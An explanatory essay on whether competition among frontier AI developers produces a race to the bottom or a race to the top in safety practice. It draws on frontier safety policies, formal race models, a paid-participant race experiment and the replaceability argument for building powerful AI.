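# Race to the bottom or race to the top: how competition changes safety practice at frontier AI developers

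## What the two races are and how to tell them apart

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. They compete for customers, researchers and investment. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI also appear in comparisons of safety practice.

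Some observers expect this competition to cause a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their safety effort because rivals have lowered theirs or might. Others expect a race to the top, in which one competitor's better safety practice gives the others a reason to match or exceed it. Safety effort here includes testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, filtering what it tells users, guarding it against theft, and delaying a launch when the tests go badly.

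### Where the phrases come from

"Race to the bottom", the older of the two phrases, comes from American corporate law. A US company can incorporate in a state where it does little business, and that state collects fees and taxes from it. In 1890 New Jersey passed a permissive law that made incorporating cheap, in order to attract companies, and Delaware set out to copy it. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in a Supreme Court case in 1933, described this kind of competition as a race of laxity. The law professor William Cary made the same criticism of Delaware in 1974 and called for national standards. Other scholars thought that competition between states improved corporate law, and their view brought the phrase "race to the top" into the debate.

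The AI version differs in that frontier developers have mostly written their own rules, whereas Delaware wrote rules for other people's companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), describes the downward race step by step. One company cuts its safety testing to launch sooner, which improves its expected position and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut theirs to catch up. They all end up in roughly the same relative positions as before, but spending less on safety than they would have liked.

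Anthropic adopted the phrase "race to the top" to describe its own strategy. *Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) had already warned that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy AI. Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Senate that the safety measures in the newly launched Claude 2 contributed to a "race to the top" on safety, and that he hoped others would raise the bar further (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). By 2025 he was using the two phrases as a pair. Fortune (2025) reported his contrast between companies that compete to build safer systems and companies that compete to release products as fast as possible without regard for the risks.

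Amodei gave a fuller account on the Lex Fridman Podcast in late 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). His main example was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Anthropic started an early interpretability team when the work had no commercial use, and published the results. Other companies then started their own teams. Amodei thought some of them found the work inspiring and some worried about looking less responsible than Anthropic. Once they had copied it, Anthropic lost whatever advantage the work had given it and needed a new practice to lead with.

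Anthropic has used "race to the top" fairly loosely. In *Red teaming and model evaluations*, a statement for the UK government, it said it had given away data from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to stimulate such a race. Sharing data makes good practice easier for rivals, rather than putting them under pressure to adopt it. Both help and pressure fit the definition above because they give a rival a reason to do better. But they would leave different evidence, and only pressure depends on rivals caring how they compare.

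### The parts of a frontier safety policy

Much of the argument depends on frontier safety policies, the published documents in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, surveyed the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed nine recurring elements. Four of the nine contain most of the reasoning behind these policies, and biological weapons are a convenient example for illustrating them.

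A developer first sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that METR surveyed, Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon of mass destruction.

The next step is a test such as an uplift trial, in which researchers give novices a task related to weapons work, let some of them use the model, and compare how far each group gets. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also measured how well the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen.

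If the model crosses the threshold, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the policy calls for a safeguard, a measure that reduces the harm the model can do. To guard against the misuse of models for biological weapons, developers have used classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. They have also tightened security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

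The last part is the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model until the required safeguards are in place. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI's framework has a separate threshold for each stage. The company commits not to deploy a model above its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Above "Critical", it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. The pause commitment is the part most vulnerable to competition, because a developer that keeps it must stop while rivals that made no such promise continue.

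### Four layers of practice

A company can improve its written safety policy while its conduct gets worse. So it helps to look separately at what a company writes, what it tests, which safeguards it runs, and when it releases a model or holds it back. We would expect the two races to have different effects on each.

| Layer | If developers are racing to the bottom | If developers are racing to the top |
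|---|---|---|
| What a company writes | It softens or drops promises that rivals have not made or have abandoned | Rivals publish policies like the leader's, and some go further |
| What it tests | It runs fewer or shorter tests when a rival's launch is close | Rivals take up the leader's tests and open their models to outside testers |
| Which safeguards it runs | It loosens filters or security that rivals do without | A safeguard that one company introduces appears at the others |
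| When it releases or holds back | It brings launches forward to match rivals, and nobody waits alone | One company's delay makes it harder for the others to rush |

The layers differ in how much they demand of a developer and how much outsiders can see. Publishing a document takes little effort, and everyone can read it. Testing takes staff and calendar time, and outsiders see only what the developer chooses to report. Holding back a finished model costs revenue from the first day. If reputation drives the race to the top, its effects should appear first in the documents. Time pressure should do the most harm in testing and release dates, where a few weeks matter. A company could therefore be in both races at once, and someone who looked only at its published policies would see only the race to the top.

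Grey and Segerie worry about this combination. They describe "safety washing", in which a company publicises its commitments while cutting corners on testing, and they reproduce grades from the summer 2025 AI Safety Index to show how much one company's marks can vary. The index is produced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic received an A- for sharing information and a D for its preparedness for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The D was the best grade any of the seven companies got in that category. Neither category corresponds closely to one of the four layers, but the gap is a reason not to infer a company's conduct from what it discloses.

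### The average developer and the least careful one

The same index also illustrates a second distinction, between raising the average and raising the lowest score. For sharing information, the seven companies scored 3.7, 3.0, 3.0, 2.3, 1.0, 1.0 and 0, with Anthropic at the top and DeepSeek at the bottom. The average is 2.0. Suppose the four leaders push one another upward and each gains half a point. The average rises to about 2.3. That would be a real race to the top, but the least careful developer would still score zero.

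Steven Adler's main complaint in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025) is that pressure to be safer is different from making sure that nobody acts unsafely. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says the missing piece is getting every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough, which he calls the "adoption problem". He points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. He accepts that competition produces some improvements, and proposes combining the race to the top with a legal minimum for safety.

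How much the weakest safety standard matters depends on the harm. If one widely available model will help someone make a pathogen, filters on the other models won't stop that person, so the least careful developer sets the risk, provided its model is capable enough to be useful. With accidents inside a company, each developer that trains a dangerous system adds its own chance of losing control of it. An improvement at any one of them therefore removes some risk, and the average standard, weighted towards the most capable developers, is reasonable to track. The weakest standard may also be outside these companies. Amodei told the Senate that even if responsible developers succeeded, bad actors could build their own AI, steal it, or repurpose an open-source model.

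A race to the bottom can also leave the least careful developer's practices unchanged while more careful developers lower their standards towards it. A wide gap between the best and worst developers on a single date is therefore not evidence of either race. To tell them apart, one has to compare safety practices on at least two dates and see which developers changed.

### What counts as a race effect

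Even with two dates, a change in safety practice is weak evidence of a race by itself, because developers have many reasons to change that are unrelated to their rivals. A change counts as a race effect only if the developer was responding to what a rival had done or what it expected a rival to do. The test is whether the developer would have made the same change at about the same time if its competitors had behaved differently.

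Corporate law offers a cautionary example. Scholars argued for decades over whether competition from other states was making Delaware's corporate law better or worse. In *Delaware's Competition*, Roe (2003) argued that this debate was misconceived because Delaware's main competitive pressure came from the federal government, which could take over any big issue or threaten to. If he is right, scholars had attributed real changes in the law to the wrong cause.

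Government pressure is an obvious rival explanation in AI as well. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it lists beside the RSP in *Voluntary commitments* and presents as part of its response to the new legal requirements. A competitor that publishes a similar document in 2026 may be imitating Anthropic or complying with California's law. The policies of late 2023 are better evidence of imitation because these laws did not yet exist, although the companies were already under political pressure, and seven of them had announced voluntary commitments at the White House that July.

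Rising capability also makes it harder to tell whether competition caused a change in safety practice. Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 under its own policy, because its models were approaching a threshold. That decision can be explained without reference to rivals. Other companies then introduced similar classifiers, and Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of the RSP's third version, counts this among the successes of a strategy that it judges to have worked only in part. It may be right, but OpenAI's models were approaching the same danger at about the same time. According to METR, OpenAI had found that versions of its deep research system, before it added safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. That finding gave OpenAI a reason to build a filter regardless of what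 Anthropic did.

A developer that changes its safety practice because it has learned more can look as if it is backsliding. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so a pass no longer settles whether the danger is high or low. It also reports that laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are out before the results arrive. A developer loses very little safety by dropping a test that has stopped being informative. Shorter testing times are also ambiguous. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Amodei said he wanted safety testing to be automatic and as fast as possible without losing rigour. Achieving that would shorten testing, but cutting tests to beat a competitor's launch could shorten it just as much.

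The order of events helps separate these cases, especially when a change closely follows a rival's move and comes before any law requires it. The company's stated reasons also help, but they should be discounted somewhat, since a firm would rather attribute a retreat to something it learned than to pressure from a competitor. The most direct written evidence is a rival-contingent clause, a passage in a safety policy that explicitly makes a developer's duties depend on what competitors do.

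Even when a developer is clearly responding to rivals, it may be unclear whether competition has improved or weakened its safety practice. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. Rivals' conduct plainly influenced that decision. It could be read as a careful company giving way once others had gone ahead, or as a sensible judgement that a release does less to speed up a race when comparable models are already public.

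## Why competition can lower safety effort: models and an experiment

Anthropic gave a narrowing lead as its reason for deploying Claude in 2023, and in the best-known formal model of an AI race, a narrowing lead reduces safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) asks how much effort a team can put into safety and still stay ahead of a close rival. Its answer is a short formula, and understanding where the formula comes from makes the later models easier to follow.

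### A leader and a challenger

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, that is fixed during the race, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams' safety levels don't affect the outcome.

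A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's project succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For companies, *e* is probably better understood as the share of the winner's gains that the losers miss out on than as hostility.

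Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest challenger by *D* (Armstrong and colleagues write Δ). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the challenger can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. The challenger's project would then succeed with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, so that is its payoff from overtaking. If it stays behind, the leader's project succeeds with probability *s*, and the challenger gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays when

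*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

If the leader sets its safety level above *D*/*e*, the challenger has a reason to undercut the leader. Since safety can't exceed 1, the highest level the leader can choose without giving the challenger that reason is min(1, *D*/*e*).

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would be overtaken. The challenger could win with a level just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it would get by staying behind. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, overtaking and staying behind would both be worth 0.2 to the challenger, so it would gain nothing by overtaking. The leader therefore settles at 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can choose full safety. The challenger would have to cut its safety level to just under 0.5 to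 overtake, and a 50% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than the leader's certain success.

| Leader's advantage (*D*) | Safety at *e* = 0.25 | Safety at *e* = 0.5 | Safety at *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The top row is too extreme to take literally, because it assumes that a team can always gain a little speed by giving up a little safety. In the more plausible pattern below it, the leader's safety depends on how close the challenger is and how bad losing would be. The leader lowers its safety because of what the challenger could do, even if the challenger has not yet lowered its own. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that small steps could lead to the same result more slowly, as each team trims its precautions slightly, sees the others do the same, and trims them again.

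### The number of rivals and what they know

To find the overall chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability outweigh what a team can gain by skimping on precautions, so the race is safer. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2.

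| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest case. If a team doesn't know where it stands, cutting safety improves its odds only slightly and makes its project less safe in all the cases where it would have won anyway. A leader that can see a challenger right behind it has a much stronger reason to cut safety. Knowing everyone's capability is less safe than knowing only one's own, except when μ and *e* are both low, when it is safer.

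Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance was a fair description of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. Frontier developers now publish benchmark scores with their releases, so the last column is closer to their situation, although each also has unreleased models that its rivals can't measure.

Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table. When everyone's capability is public, this happens because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own, with an average gap of 0.33 instead of 0.67. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% for two teams to 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

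Later models disagree about whether adding competitors makes the race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the chance of catastrophe rises. But in an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that additional players make everyone less reckless, and that the danger comes from having at least two competitors.

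In Polborn's model, all the players end up at the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more than others. The most reckless player alone determines which levels are stable. If AI development works like that, making the typical developer more careful would change little. In most race models, danger increases with the number of competitors, but the exceptions are a reason to be wary of predicting the effect of a merger or a new entrant from the number of companies alone.

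### Whether more danger slows the race

Armstrong and colleagues' model is little help in predicting whether developers would slow down once the technology became frightening enough, because its teams choose a safety level once and the race ends. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and observe what the other has done. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions' preparedness, rises at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1, where 1 is a firm's full speed. Once the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. A firm at the threshold can stay there by developing at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, and there is no danger if both do so.

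Each firm's profits grow at a rate α as it improves its own models and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival improves. Suppose both firms are level with the threshold. If both pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), because the rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − *g*)α. The outcome depends on how these two amounts compare with the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh measure as a rate, averaged in a way that allows for its growth during the race. If the danger is below the smaller amount, pacing together isn't worthwhile for either firm and can't last. If it is above the larger amount, a firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does, so endless racing isn't stable. Between the two, racing and pacing are both stable.

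In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. They set the danger at 0.9, in the middle range. On their formulas, pacing together from a tie is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing together is worth 0.345, so both firms would be about 16% better off if neither raced. But a firm with a small lead that slows down for a while against a rival that keeps racing gets 0.340, about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to keep both firms racing. The same two firms with the same technology can therefore end up either pacing or racing together, depending on what each expects the other to do.

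Fudenberg and Koh conclude that greater danger favours pacing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Its model has a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which firms deploy as fast as they can although they expect to lose by it, and a higher risk of catastrophe widens this range. Much of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes a firm can expect if it waits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind still earns profits, and the danger goes away if both firms hold back. In the 2025 model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a firm that lets a rival go first still faces the catastrophe, without a chance at the prize.

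Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that, above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it. With fewer firms, that expected value is positive. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an article about the paper, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could be one reason executives who publicly warn about catastrophic AI keep building it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such executives may sincerely want regulation, because a rule that binds everybody would let them spend more on safety without falling behind.

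The effect of extra resources also depends on the critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm has room to spend on both speed and safety. With many firms, they increase the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few developers, which roughly describes frontier AI.

Fudenberg and Koh also reverse the 2013 finding about information. In an extension of their model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result. A firm that secretly races during this delay gains a lead before its rival can respond. If *g* is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. In the middle range of danger, the two firms can usually keep pacing only if the delay is below some maximum. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator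 such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

The two results are compatible because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. A team that learns a rival is close can only cut its own safety effort in advance. Firms that can watch each other and respond can instead hold back for as long as they see each other doing so. Developers revise their plans many times a year, so the repeated game seems the better guide here, and openness about internal models looks more helpful than the 2013 paper would suggest.

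### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Competition distorts a developer's choices in at least two ways. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calls the first the contest. Moving faster improves a developer's odds of winning the market, but the industry's total prize is the same at any speed. The second is the hazard externality. A catastrophe would destroy every developer's business, but each developer considers only its own loss when deciding how fast to go.

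Gan's model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

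A developer will delay another month only if doing so removes enough danger. If a single rule governed all three developers, the industry would accept a month's delay that lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25%, the assumed monthly cost of getting money later. Acting separately, each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it requires three times the reduction, or 0.75%. The contest between developers raises the required reduction by another 7.5 percentage points, to about 8.3%, which is 33 times what the industry would require under a single rule.

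| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the table, which removes the contest first, the contest accounts for 91% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If Gan removes the externality first, the risk drops to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the difference. The order matters because the two distortions multiply. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to it. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

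The contest's large share also comes partly from an assumption. Gan assumed that racing developers use half their computing power for capability research and then made the contest strong enough to produce that figure, so the contest accounts for whatever part of that half the other forces don't explain. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they don't estimate any real developer's behaviour. The finding that both distortions matter and make each other worse is more credible than any of the percentages.

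Gan holds safety research at 5% of computing power, so the main result is about speed rather than cuts to safety work. In a variation where everyone's safety share rises to 25%, the racing developers raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. A common rule with the same safety share would bring it to 4%. Safer technology makes speed less dangerous, so developers go faster and lose part of the benefit. Because no developer has cut its safety budget, an outsider who tracked only those budgets would miss this.

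The models also differ on whether one careful developer can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan's results are less encouraging. If one of the three developers cuts its research to the level that a common rule would set, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If the cut is small, rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with the rest of the business and speed up when it is small.

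### When competition leaves safety intact

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competition does not reduce safety if the leader's advantage is at least *e*. Leads in AI have often been short, so other ways to prevent this harm are worth considering.

The leader could maintain a higher level of safety if safety slowed development less. Suppose each unit of safety reduces speed by *k* units instead of one. To get past the leader, the challenger would then have to cut its safety by *D*/*k*, and the leader could maintain a safety level of min(1, *D*/(*ke*)). In the earlier example, with a lead *D* of 0.2 and an enmity *e* of 0.5, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. Shortening a test from two weeks to two days would lower *k*, as long as the test remained equally rigorous. If customers prefer safer models strongly enough, *k* falls to zero or below, and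 a developer no longer has to choose between safety and winning.

A smaller reward for finishing first would also help. An agreement can change the payoffs directly, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model to one such agreement, a promise to share extreme profits. Losing may also matter less if the first company's advantage is weak, for instance because customers can easily switch to a later model. Gan shows that if all developers published their capability findings at once, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, publication is late and incomplete, and it would also reach foreign competitors, so this is more useful as a thought experiment than as a policy.

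Safety effort also depends on who pays for the harm. In the 2013 model, a team that causes a disaster is no worse off than if another team had caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment. A company that expects to pay for its own accidents has a reason to be careful even if its rivals are not. How well this works depends on whether people in a race respond to a personal penalty, which an experiment can test.

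### A race game with paid participants

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played the part of a company in a technological race against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, and when it ended, the player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. Only a winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The risk grew with the proportion of their moves that were Unsafe,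 up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. A player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect about 5. In the two higher-risk groups, then, players who never switched between Safe and Unsafe did best by matching each other, and both did better if they matched on Safe. This is much like the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

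Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected players to be safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after people behaved differently from their original model. Participants in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so the size of the penalty may matter when it starts out low. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the 10% group played months after most of the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is also no longer statistically significant in regressions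 that account for nationality and earlier events in the game.

The better-known findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient is about 0.6, so the odds of an Unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after an Unsafe move by the rival as after a Safe one. The type of regression they had registered allows for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout. In that regression, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057), so part of what looks like imitation may be a difference between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as the effect of one move on the next.

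The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only when both players had just played Safe. Even that result is significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not in another (*p* = 0.11). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect of being ahead is to make Unsafe more likely. The experiment gives only weak support for the idea that falling behind pushes people towards risk, though it may well do so.

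To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, in which players gradually switch to strategies that earn more. Han and other colleagues had used such models to study how incentives and regulation change the amount of unsafe play in an AI race. According to the 2026 paper, those models often left out players who respond to their rival, although real safety policies include clauses that depend on what rivals do. The new model has four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move.

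Always playing Safe is never stable in this model, because a rival can play Unsafe once, return to Safe, and win by half a step at very little risk. The best strategy depends on the maximum risk. At 10% it is to always play Unsafe, and at 60% it is to start Unsafe and then copy the rival. At 90% it is to start Safe and then copy the rival, because a player half a step behind an unsafe rival never faces the setback. That last result depends on the rule that only winners can suffer the setback, whereas a real company can have a serious accident without leading the market. When players strongly favour the strategy with the highest payoff, the model predicts almost no Unsafe play at 90%, but participants in the experiment chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han matched the data more closely by adding a good deal of random behaviour to the model.

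A game like this can show that unsafe racing doesn't require unusually reckless people. The participants had no special stake in technology, their taste for gambling didn't predict their choices, and most of their moves were unsafe even when the possible penalty was severe. The results are also some evidence against relying on ever larger penalties, at least when the penalty is already high.

The experiment can't show how often a frontier developer would make the same choice, because it left out nearly everything that might restrain a company, including lawyers, safety staff, customers who may leave, governments that may intervene and the chance to negotiate with rivals. Participants had two minutes to decide and about £2 at stake. A company may have billions of dollars at stake in a launch, so the pressure on it could be either weaker or stronger than in the game. The setback in the game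 also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the catastrophes in the formal models hurt everyone.

The design also leaves open the central question of whether competition made players choose Unsafe more often. Every participant had a rival, and Unsafe earned more points in each round even apart from the race, so some players may have chosen it just for those points. The experiment had no comparison group playing alone for the same rewards, which it would need to measure the rival's effect.

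## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

The models and the experiment begin with the competitors already in the race. They leave out the decision to enter it, which is puzzling when the people entering think the technology could be catastrophic. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did think so, and the usual justification for building it anyway goes like this:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
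2. A careful developer is less likely to cause a catastrophe than whoever would otherwise take its place.
3. So a careful developer makes the world safer by building powerful AI itself and staying at or near the front.

Ethicists call this a replaceability argument because it rests on the premise that someone else would do the same thing in your place. An arms dealer who points out that the customer could buy the same guns next door is using only that premise, to excuse the sale. In the AI version, the conclusion is stronger: a careful developer does some good by joining in. That conclusion depends on a further assumption, often unstated, that the careful developer's presence does not make its rivals much faster or more careless.

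### From OpenAI's first emails to Anthropic's safety policy

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hold the technology for the world through a nonprofit and support all regulation. OpenAI launched that December. The exchange became public through later litigation between the two men and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

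Altman's email contains the first premise and the conclusion but gives no reason to think Google would be careless. Musk came closer to giving one in February 2016, when he wrote that a win for Google's DeepMind would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His worry was more about who would control powerful AI than about accidents.

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued instead that safety researchers need frontier models, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It expected rapid progress to continue as computing power grew, which comes close to the first premise, but it did not argue outright that others would build the same systems regardless. It also admitted that safety-motivated research could accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology.

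The research argument justifies less than the replaceability argument does. A developer could satisfy it by training large models and keeping them in the laboratory, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022. Anthropic needs a further argument to justify selling them. *Claude's Constitution*, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that commercial success pays for frontier research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. It also states the replaceability argument more plainly than *Core Views* did, saying that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It calls this a "calculated bet".

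Amodei was more categorical in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

A month later Anthropic put a version of the argument into its safety policy, in the revision that dropped its promise to pause alone. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on what several developers do. If one paused to put safeguards in place while others went ahead without strong ones, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the one that had paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation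 "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, identifies this as the company's main justification for the revision. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also told TIME, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

One step in the policy's reasoning is doubtful, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace only if they were also the fastest. If Anthropic paused, the new leaders would most likely be OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both have frontier safety policies. The argument should therefore compare the careful developer with whichever company would take the lead in its place. The difference between their protections may be much smaller than the gap between the best and worst companies in the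 industry.

### What the argument needs, in numbers

Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with its most powerful system, and its only rival has a 20% chance. These invented figures make it easier to see what the argument depends on.

One possibility is that only the first system matters, perhaps because its owner could use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. If each developer is equally likely to finish first, the chance of catastrophe is half of the careful developer's 5% plus half of the rival's 20%, or 12.5%. If the rival were the only developer, it would be 20%. The careful developer's participation therefore lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points, which is its chance of finishing first multiplied by the difference between the two developers' risks.

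But a rival with nobody to race might take more time over safety. If that cut its risk by more than a third, to below 12.5%, the world would have been better off without the careful developer. Race models differ on whether the risk would fall that far. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no challenger chooses complete safety. In Gan's, when one of three developers slows sharply, the overall risk falls by only about a quarter.

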